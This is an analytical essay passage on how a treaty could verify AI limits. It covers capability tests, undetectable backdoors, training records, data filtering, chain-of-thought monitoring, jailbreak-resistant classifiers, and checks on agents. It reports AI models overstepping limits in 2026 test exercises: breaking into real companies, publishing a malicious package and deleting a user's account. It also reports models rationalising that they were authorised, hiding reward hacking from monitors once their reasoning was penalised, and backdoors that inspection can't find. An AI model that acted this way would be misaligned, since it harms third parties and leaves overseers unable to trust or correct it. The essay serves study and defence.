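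Most of the difficulty is that tests measure a model's capabilities unreliably, even though its weights and the tools around it determine what it can do. Part of it is that the terms are unclear, which the parties can fix. For example, "can hack" might mean with or without a search engine, and on the first attempt or the thousandth. If the treaty specifies the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, *C*(*m*) becomes the maximum over a shorter list of methods, and a thorough tester may be able to get close to it. Listing in advance every capability that ought to cause concern is a harder drafting problem, which Petrie and colleagues also raise.

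### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Since questioning the model may not settle the matter, the Verifier's software could inspect the weights directly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical result about how far such an inspection can go. Its example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier to approve or reject loan applications. The classifier works well, but the firm keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an application that the bank would reject, change a few insignificant digits and get it approved.

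An honest training procedure produces a classifier *h*, which labels each input *x* either −1 or +1. The dishonest procedure produces another classifier, *h*′, and a key. Given the key and any input *x*, a second program finds an input *x*′ very close to *x* that *h*′ labels the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell *h*′ from an honestly trained *h* with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

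Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, one for an inspector who can only query the model and one for an inspector who can see inside it.

The result for an inspector who can only ask the model questions applies to any model. It assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as much of online commerce already does. The backdoor responds to inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature. The inspector therefore can't find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. For a capability cap, this means the Verifier can't rule out a backdoor by adding any number of secret questions to the test.

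In the other result, the inspector has the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, and still can't find the backdoor. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and small networks with one hidden layer of random units. Both start from a large collection of random features of the input and learn how much weight to give each. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For the first kind of model, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and for the second, that it is hard to find a tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph. Nobody has proved either assumption, though both are standard in the field.

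Large language models are not on that list. Their training adjusts all the weights over a very long run, and Goldwasser and colleagues, who call their result a proof of concept, leave open whether anyone can hide a backdoor as undetectably in models trained by other popular methods. They also suspect that backdoors planted through doctored training data would leave statistical traces, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title. Inspecting a language model's weights may therefore still be useful, but a Verifier can't take a clean inspection as proof that there is no backdoor, because the theorem shows that some models are guaranteed to pass whether or not they contain one.

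It might be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it. The bank could add random noise to every application before the classifier reads it, which would drown out a small trigger. But the bank has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and a trainer who knows what noise to expect can prepare a trigger that survives it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature-based backdoors can also persist through a little further training. In 2025, Goldwasser and her co-author Vaikuntanathan published work on removing backdoors without detecting them.

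### Records of the training

If a finished model can hide something from every inspector, the Verifier can instead check how the Prover made the model. A proof of training is evidence that a particular set of weights came from a stated combination of data, code and random numbers. The training transcripts in Shavit's scheme can serve as this proof, and the Verifier can check them by having parts of the training repeated.

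Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verified training as a defence against their own construction. Since their dishonest trainer needs to tamper only with the random numbers, the record has to show where those came from. The Verifier could supply them, or the two sides could produce them together by coin-flipping, in which each side picks a secret digit and sends the other a commitment to it. Then both reveal their digits and keep the last digit of the sum. If the Prover picked 4 and the Verifier 9, the result is 3. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to a digit before seeing the other's. With longer numbers, the result can seed all the randomness in a training run.

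Random spot checks alone could miss this kind of tampering. Suppose a transcript divides the training into 1,000 segments and the Verifier repeats 50 of them, chosen at random. If the Prover tampered with only the first segment, the Verifier has a 5 per cent chance of catching it. The Verifier should therefore always check the start of the run and sample the rest.

A more serious limitation is that a proof of training shows only that the program ran as written, not that the program is acceptable. Goldwasser and colleagues note that verified training suits a customer who already has a standard training algorithm and is only paying for computing power. Verified training is much harder to use when the trainer also supplies the expertise. A leading AI developer supplies both the computing power and the expertise. It writes its own training code, changes it constantly and regards it as one of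 its most valuable secrets.

Harack and colleagues therefore want the Verifier to check the code too, ideally fully automatically, since the wrong code could get around a regulation. Rice's theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, shows that no program can decide for every other program whether its behaviour has a given property, so a perfect checker is impossible. But an agreement doesn't need a perfect checker; it could require developers to build their training code from approved components and refer anything unusual for further review. New training methods are unusual almost by definition, however, so a strict rule would delay a lot of legitimate research and a lax one would let too much through. Petrie and colleagues think hardware could plausibly help verify that nobody has trained a model to underperform on tests, but that doing so while preserving privacy would be very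 difficult.

Even so, the record helps the Verifier, because training code and data are written in languages that people and programs can read, unlike a model's few hundred billion weights.

### Limits on training data

With the training data on record, the parties could try regulating the data instead of the ability. They would replace "no model may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon" with "no developer may train on text that this filter flags". The second rule is a function in the required sense, and training on even one flagged document would violate it.

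*Deep Ignorance* tests whether such a rule would achieve anything. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on the full collection and others on a version from which they had tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

The filter worked in two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for words from a blocklist, which an AI model had compiled from about 24,000 specialist documents. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these words and were kept without further checks. A small AI classifier then assessed the rest to determine which to remove. Running the classifier used 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model, and filtering took about a day and a half in total on 80 chips.

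The researchers also tried a stricter version that dropped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught. They compared the two versions in the last part of training, where the strict filter removed 9.36 per cent of documents and the two-stage filter removed 4.96 per cent. The classifier had cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist caught, and if its judgements were right, those documents were false alarms.

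The filtered models did no worse on general knowledge. They did about as well as chance on a version of the biology test in which they couldn't compare the answer options. They also substantially resisted an attack that trained them for 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology papers. They resisted more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of protection.

Under a treaty, the attacker would be a state, whereas O'Brien and colleagues were considering outsiders who download a published model. They point out that assembling good specialist text may cost such outsiders tens of thousands of dollars, which is a trivial sum for a state. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two chips. A Verifier could rule out a secret stock of a thousand chips and still miss two, although a larger model would need more. None of the defences they tested, alone or combined,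 withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the relevant passages to read.

A more basic objection is that a model can gain dangerous abilities from harmless data. A model that has read every ordinary biology textbook and reasons well might work out some of what the filter removed. The experiment can't show whether a model that reasons much better would do this, because training each of these models took only about 2.3 × 10²² operations by the rule of thumb for training compute, or about 1/440 of the EU threshold.

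In one of its failed experiments, the researchers trained models on deliberately false documents about weapons-related biology, hoping to obscure any remaining knowledge. Scores on the biology test often went up instead. The researchers guess that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. That would not mean the models had learned to make a weapon, so the result is suggestive but weak evidence for the objection.

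The researchers suspect the filter worked because filtering suits precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. Filtering seems to work much less well on tendencies. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. Filtering also looks unlikely to work against hacking, since much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, and a developer can't remove all the programming from the training data and still have a useful model. A data rule could therefore be a sensible part of a ban on biological weapons knowledge but nearly useless against hacking, even though software could verify it equally well in both cases.

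### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives the Verifier another digital object to examine, written in plain language. Harack and colleagues suggest that software could read this text while the model runs and check it for forbidden kinds of reasoning. The parties might agree, for example, that no model may plan to deceive its operators, and have an AI evaluator read the transcripts.

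The written reasoning is not a full account of what the model computed. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* concedes this but argues that the reasoning usually doesn't need to be complete, as long as a reader can use it to identify particular aspects of the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Reasoning that leaves out most of the computation may still reveal a plan.

Training can weaken this evidence, as Google found. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task. The run was not part of any production model.

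*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. During training, words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

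If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The recall of an evaluator that caught every hack the model mentioned, and no others, would have fallen from 89 per cent to 64 per cent. An evaluator that only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

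OpenAI had seen something similar in the experiments behind *CoT Monitoring*, when it deliberately rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor approved of. A little of this training helped, but with too much, the models learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking at a significant rate.

It is uncertain how long written reasoning will stay useful. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models were poor at shaping their reasoning on request, which suggested that they would also be poor at disguising it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than other models at shaping its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

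By November OpenAI was less reassuring. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can give models more control over their reasoning. It also found that models with lower perplexity or certain changes in architecture can do more without writing any reasoning down. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. Pachocki's proposed cap on how well models predict text might therefore help to keep their reasoning visible, as well as limit their capability.

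Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer, without using a monitor that the model could learn to fool. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case through training against a monitor, and all three improved.

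If a treaty punished the Prover whenever a model's reasoning mentioned a forbidden plan, the easiest way to comply would be to train the model to stop mentioning such plans. The Prover would then be doing deliberately what Google's engineers did by accident when they penalised reasoning text. The parties would do better to treat suspicious reasoning as a reason to look further, and to ban any training penalty that acts on the reasoning text. A training record could show whether the Prover had obeyed this ban, provided that the software reading the code could recognise such a penalty, including one applied unintentionally.

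## A ban on helping people build weapons

Limits on training and capability apply to a model before anyone uses it. A treaty could instead let developers build capable models but restrict what those models do for people. It might prohibit deployed models from helping anyone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI already enforce versions of this rule on their own users, so there is evidence about how well software can apply it.

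Harack and colleagues expect use to be harder to regulate than development. People use the same model for many purposes, and what they type into it is often more private than training code. A small amount of use might also be enough to produce a weapon, so a Verifier would have to examine a large share of all use.

### The plan and the transcript

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Harack and colleagues describe two digital objects that a Verifier could check. The Prover writes an inference plan before the model goes into service. The plan specifies which model will run (identified by a hash), on which machines, which topics are off limits, how much computing each request may use, and which rules apply to which users. An inference transcript records what then happened. It contains at least the model's hash, the request, the answer and some metadata.

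The Verifier's software first checks that the plan forbids what the treaty forbids. Unlike a training set, a plan is short enough that a human assessor could usefully read it. The Prover's hardware then commits to each transcript as the model produces it. Later, software confirms that the declared model gave the recorded answer, either by checking the hardware's signature or by running the model again with the same random numbers. An AI evaluator reads the exchange and decides whether the model gave forbidden help.

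The evaluator can read the model's answer during generation or afterwards. Reading during generation lets it cut off a dangerous answer, but it has to be fast and use little compute, and the Verifier's test material has to be stored on the Prover's machines. Reading the answer later in a neutral data centre can be much more thorough, but by then the user already has it.

Both depend on having a transcript. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring inference requires knowing about all of it, and a copy of the weights running on an undeclared machine leaves no record. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely. This can't work for a model whose weights the developer has already published.

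### One question, two askers

Suppose a user gives a model the source code of a hospital's appointment system and asks how someone could get in without a password. The model finds a flaw and explains it. This exchange is lawful if the user is a tester the hospital hired to look for weaknesses, but the same exchange, word for word, breaks the rule if the user is an intruder who stole the code.

An evaluator that reads only the exchange can't tell the two users apart, because it receives identical input in both cases. If it always gives the same verdict on the same text, it is wrong about one of them. If its verdicts are partly random, it flags both with the same probability *q*. Over many such pairs, its recall and false-alarm rate both equal *q*, so an evaluator that stops 90 per cent of the intruders also stops 90 per cent of the testers. A more intelligent evaluator would do no better,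 because the distinguishing fact would still be missing from its input.

This is an everyday problem in computer security. Anthropic, describing the safeguards on its Fable 5 model, lists activities that security professionals carry out as part of their jobs, such as gaining access by unexpected means and developing exploits (working attacks on a flaw). The company says context separates this work from an attack: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It expected to block such requests until it had better ways of limiting access to known good actors. That is roughly the policy of setting *q* close to one, and it means honest testers are refused too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

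This is probably less of a problem in biology and chemistry. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for complete instructions for producing a nerve agent, so the text alone is strong evidence of a violation. But a vaccine laboratory's questions about a dangerous virus are closer to the hospital case.

### Putting the user into the record

The obvious remedy is to give the evaluator information beyond the exchange. Companies have tried adding the user's verified identity, declared purpose and account history.

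OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. The company checks the identity of people who say they defend computer systems, and its models refuse fewer requests from those it approves. Under its current programme, Daybreak, the request itself can include the user's status. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a request to one of its models gets the standard safeguards unless it includes a particular field. A transcript that kept this field would show which set of rules the user had claimed. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, with separate inference plans for different categories of user.

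Verifying the user's identity doesn't show the evaluator that the hospital agreed to this test, since even a qualified tester can break into a system without permission.

Asking users to declare their purpose comes closer to supplying the missing fact. Applicants to Anthropic's verification programme must describe their security work, give details of who they are and attest to their own security. One of the access tiers covers authorised penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent. But a declaration is only a claim, and an intruder can make the same one. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A false declaration does at least leave evidence that can count against the user later.

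The hospital could do better by signing a digital authorisation that names the tester, the system and the dates. Software could check the signature and compare the named system with the one in the transcript. The evaluator could then tell the two users apart, as long as the signing key belonged to the hospital and nobody had stolen it.

Account history can also provide evidence of a user's purpose. A single request about a login page reveals little, but six months of requests might show that the user works through one employer's systems in turn, or that the targets have nothing in common. This evidence doesn't prove purpose, and a new user has no history. Relying on account history also requires the company to keep conversations that some customers want deleted. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't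 store their exchanges. OpenAI also warned of possible limits for such customers, and said that it may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose when requests arrive through another company's platform.

The people who run these programmes also make mistakes. Anthropic expects to turn down some eligible applicants and says approved users may still find legitimate work blocked.

These programmes work because the company wants to keep intruders out, but under a treaty the Prover might be vouching for its own hackers. A state's intelligence service could easily get a verified identity, a respectable purpose and a clean account history if the same state issued all three. The Verifier would have to insist on certificates from an issuer that both sides trust, and few states would want to tell such an issuer who their hackers are. The alternative is to ban the help for everyone. The Verifier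 could then check compliance from the text, but defenders would lose the tools.

### How well classifiers read

When the text of an exchange is enough to show whether it breaks the ban, verification depends on how reliably software can classify the exchange as permitted or forbidden. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its own classifiers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list in plain English of what is allowed and what isn't. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. An AI model used the list to write large numbers of example requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and rephrased these to add variety, then trained two classifiers on the results. One read each request, and the other read the answer as the model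 being guarded produced it and could stop it partway through. When the parties change the rules, they can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

The researchers invited 405 people to break an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. The participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer nearly all of ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused many harmless requests. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, refused over 95 per cent of a set of attacks not used in its training, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing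 needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

"Half the detail" shows how the word "help" can be turned into a function. To score an answer, an AI model first lists the points that a full answer would contain, and a grader counts how many are there. Somebody had to choose half of the points as the cut-off. A textbook account of how nerve agents affect the body would presumably fall below it. Two governments might well prefer one quarter or three quarters, and they would have to settle that themselves.

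A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported on three successors. The first replaced the pair of classifiers with one that evaluates the answer together with the request. The second added a small first-stage classifier that uses little compute, so the larger one had to process only about a tenth of the traffic.

The third system, meant for everyday use, begins with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers inside the model as it works. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those numbers. It passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

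Testers again tried to break each system, this time with eight questions. In the table below, a serious failure is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | Added computing (older design = 100) | Serious failures / attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
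| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

(The researchers built and calibrated their own version of the older design for this comparison, which is why its refusal rate differs from the 2025 figure.)

The newest design adds less than 1 per cent to the computation required, an impressive drop from the older design's 23.7 per cent. The gain in security is less certain because there are so few failures to compare. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none by luck alone. Expert testers working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

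Failures per attempt also differ from recall. The closest figure to recall comes from a test on about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, in which about 1.4 per cent of attacks got past the best probe used alone. That implies a recall of at most 98.6 per cent, and less if some of the attacks would have failed anyway. Nobody had designed those attacks to evade this probe, so recall against a cheating Prover could well be lower.

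Outside tests on harder material give worse results. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen a mix of toxin sequences and harmless biological sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4 per cent of the toxins and 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused none of either kind.

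If each refusal counts as a flag, the false-alarm rate for Opus is about 130 times the 0.05 per cent that Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since most ordinary traffic looks nothing like a toxin and a refusal can come from the model's own training as well as from a separate classifier. But a Prover with many biotechnology companies among its users should expect more false alarms than the published rate suggests. *BioFirewall* also cautions that a refusal doesn't show that the model screened the sequence. The measured share of toxins caught changes by a factor of about ten depending on whether refusals are treated as flags or left out of the count, so the parties would have to agree on how to count them.

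### Seventeen billion requests a day

In the example of the patients' records, most flags were wrong once violations became rare. The problem is far worse at the scale of a large AI service. Suppose the Prover's models answer 1.7 × 10¹⁰ requests a day, and one in 10 million breaks the rule. That makes 1,700 violations. Give the evaluator a recall of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent:

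- true flags: 0.95 × 1,700 ≈ 1,600
- missed violations: about 85
- false flags: 0.001 × 1.7 × 10¹⁰ = 17 million

Only about one flag in 10,500 is correct. If each flag took one minute to review, the Verifier would need about 35,000 human reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would be reading millions of private conversations. If the false-alarm rate were Anthropic's 0.05 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, there would still be 8.5 million false flags. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about one in 10 million.

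A second evaluator could read everything the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would cut the false flags to 17,000 and keep about 1,530 of the true ones, so roughly one flag in twelve would be correct. A third would leave about 17 false flags and 1,460 true ones, but the three evaluators together would have missed 240 violations.

In practice, evaluators don't make independent mistakes. If one wrongly flags a toxicologist's question, the next probably will too. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, which is part of why the combination worked well. But the probe and classifier still agreed to some extent, so each extra evaluator will help less than in the calculation.

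The classifiers are still useful to Anthropic, because a wrongly flagged request only means that someone doesn't get an answer and may be annoyed. A false alarm from a Verifier's system would put a state under suspicion of helping to build a weapon. A false-alarm rate that Anthropic can tolerate can therefore be far too high for a Verifier.

The parties could therefore write the classifier into the rule. Harack and colleagues suggest that an inference plan could require every request to pass a set of automated tests, including tests by AI models. The Prover would then have to run the agreed classifier on all traffic and withhold whatever it flags. Digital checks could verify whether the Prover did so, with almost no room for false alarms. But a Prover can follow this rule perfectly while its models help with the 85 weapons requests a day that the classifier misses.

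### What a random sample can establish

A rule of that sort can be checked without reading all 17 billion transcripts. Harack and colleagues propose running the resource-intensive checks on a random subset. The Verifier picks the subset after the Prover has committed to all the transcripts, so the Prover can't alter the chosen ones.

The calculation is the same as for a random sample of chips. If a fraction *p* of the transcripts violate the rule and the Verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

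1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1 per cent and the Verifier makes 3,000 checks, this probability is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. So if 3,000 checks find nothing, the Verifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that violations make up less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, so 3,000 would also be enough for a Prover with a thousand times as many requests.

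But 0.1 per cent of 17 billion is 17 million. A guarantee that there were fewer than 17 million violations yesterday is of little use for a rule about weapons. If one request in 10 million breaks the rule, even 10,000 checks have only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a violation.

If the Verifier increased its checks to about 30 million a day, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,700 violations. An automated reader could probably manage that many, since they are under 0.2 per cent of the traffic. The checks would find about three violations, enough to show that the Prover's models were giving forbidden help but not enough to stop it. If there were only one violation, the chance of finding it would equal the share of the traffic that the Verifier reads, so 30 million checks would miss it more than 99 per cent of the time.

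All this assumes that a check never overlooks a violation. With a recall of *r*, the chance of finding one falls to

1 − (1 − *rp*)ⁿ

and the share of violations that a clean sample can rule out grows by a factor of 1/*r*. For 3,000 clean checks, a recall of 95 per cent barely matters, moving the bound from 0.1 per cent to 0.105. At 50 per cent recall it is 0.2 per cent, and at 5 per cent recall it is 2 per cent. The recall that counts here is the one against this particular Prover, which the Verifier doesn't know.

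False alarms also undermine the calculation. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, 3,000 innocent transcripts a day would produce three flags on average, with only a 5 per cent chance of none. An honest Prover would therefore fail to get a clean result on 19 days out of 20 unless someone investigated the flags. Human assessors could handle three a day, with some loss of privacy.

Sampling therefore suits rules about what share of requests must comply, especially where each check gives a definite answer. Such rules might require that only approved models answer requests, that no request uses more than a set amount of computing, or that the agreed classifier reads all traffic. A Prover that breaks one of these rules on any useful scale will soon be caught. Where a single violation can have terrible results, sampling isn't enough, and the evaluator has to read everything, preferably before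 the user sees the answer. Even then, an evaluator with 95 per cent recall will miss one violation in twenty.

### The limits of outside filters

Better classifiers may never close that last gap. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient filter outside the model can close it.

Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads requests before they reach the model. Let *G* be any program that writes a wide variety of innocent requests, which the filter has to let through. For any such *G*, there exist a second program *G*′, about as fast as *G*, and a model *M*′ such that requests from *G*′ can make *M*′ produce harmful answers. No filter that runs much faster than *M*′ can tell these requests from the ones *G* writes.

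The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. In a small example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 55 at each step, and ends with 16. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and dividing 1,024 by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 leaves 24, so 2²⁴ has the same remainder, 16. With numbers hundreds of digits long and millions of squarings, the person who chose the two primes still gets the answer quickly, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. In the theorem, the answer to such a puzzle is needed to read an instruction hidden in a request. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the request from any other.

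The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter has much less computing power than the model and can't see the model's weights or internal workings. Ball and colleagues defend the assumption about computing power by saying that anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use it in place of the model.

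Two further theorems drop the limit on the filter's power and assume only that it can't break standard encryption. In these theorems, the model cooperates with the malicious user, who either shares a secret key with it or knows its public key. Another theorem shows that a filter that also reads the answers can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but the proof defines harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle.

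The results show that such models exist, but not that any model now in use is one, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. The results also don't measure how often a filter fails with ordinary models and ordinary attackers, so they are compatible with a measured recall of 95 or even 99 per cent. They don't cover a safeguard that reads the model's internal workings, as Anthropic's probe does.

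A Verifier has some advantages over the filter in the main theorem. It checks only a sample, can take its time, and in a neutral data centre can rerun the Prover's model and inspect its internals. But it is more likely to face a model that cooperates with users who are trying to cheat. Such a model seems far-fetched for a company selling a chatbot, which has no reason to build one that shares secret keys with intruders. A state that means to cheat on a treaty does have a reason, and it controls both the model and some of the users. Rerunning its model would confirm that every transcript was authentic, but the hidden requests would still look innocent. The Verifier would have to look for the trick in the record of how the Prover trained the model.

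## AI agents that act on outside systems

So far the Prover's model has answered a request and stopped, but an AI agent takes a series of steps, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. It might run a search, log in to a service, and then place an order or change a file on somebody else's computer. It acts through tools, which are programs that carry out the model's written commands and return a reply. When those tools are on outside systems, the Verifier can no longer check the whole transcript by running the model again.

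### Replaying half of a session

Harack and colleagues expect that a Verifier with the inference plan, the transcript and enough computing power could confirm that the transcript is correct and complete. This works for a closed inference, where the answer depends only on things in the record. If *M* is the model, *x* the request and *s* the seed for the random numbers, the answer is

*a* = *M*(*x*, *s*)

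The Verifier can recompute an agent's first action, *a*₁, in the same way. But then a reply, *r*₁, arrives from outside, and the next action depends on it:

*a*₂ = *M*(*x*, *a*₁, *r*₁, *s*)

Each of the agent's actions depends on the replies to its earlier ones. If the Prover saved the replies, the Verifier can recompute every action from them, but it can't recompute the replies because they came from machines whose code and data it doesn't have. Sending the same requests again doesn't solve this, since a price or a web page may have changed. It can also do harm, such as buying a second ticket.

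A successful replay shows only that the model would have acted as recorded if it had received the recorded replies. Suppose an agent is probing a hospital's appointment system, and the transcript contains an email, apparently from the hospital, giving permission. If the Prover wrote that email and fed it to the agent from its own server, the replay would still match every action in the transcript.

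Outside tools also create gaps in the digital perimeter. A search query can carry a secret out in coded form. A reply can contain the work of a larger model running on undeclared chips, while the compute log at the Prover's data centre would record only the small amount of computation used to make the request. Commitments at the gateway fix which bits went in and out, but not what happened to them outside.

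The effects of an agent's actions also occur on the outside system. If an agent deletes a stranger's file, the transcript contains the command and perhaps a one-word acknowledgement. The file was on a machine that nobody in the verification scheme monitors and whose owner never signed the agreement.

### The 2026 test intrusions

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, in transcripts the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

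All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no Internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. None of the prompts stated which systems were in bounds.

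Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. An internal research model lost its practice target when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for giving up didn't work. It later broke into a third party's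 machine.

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It wrote that the models had believed, arguably with reason, that they were in a simulation.

### What the models could have known

Anthropic changed its mind after a closer study, published in September as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each reply that the model had received from its tools, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the replies to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only three points, about 1 per cent of its actions. In 72 per cent of its actions it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address the question.

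The 79 per cent figure would be more informative alongside a false-alarm rate, which is how often the same copies would mistake a well-made simulation for the real thing. Test builders add realistic details, so the copies might make this mistake quite often. The copies also had to say whether the evidence was real or simulated, while the original model could ignore the question. Neither point explains why the model so often called the same evidence simulated.

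Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to the upload, this time adding stronger signs that the network was real. In about 88 per cent of these runs, up from 11 per cent, the model wrote that the target might be real. But it still acted outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time, as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public Internet.

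Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but in re-runs it questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75 per cent of cases. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no permission. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it touched the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

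Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate.

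### What an evaluator could have known

A Verifier's evaluator would be worse off than the models because it would have only the transcript, while they could have tested their surroundings. Anthropic tested an AI monitor in this position. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent.

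In the research model's transcript, by contrast, it helped to let the evaluator see the reasoning. The monitor caught the incident only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the commands or replies. Anthropic suggests this may be because it is hard to tell from the transcript alone that the model did any harm.

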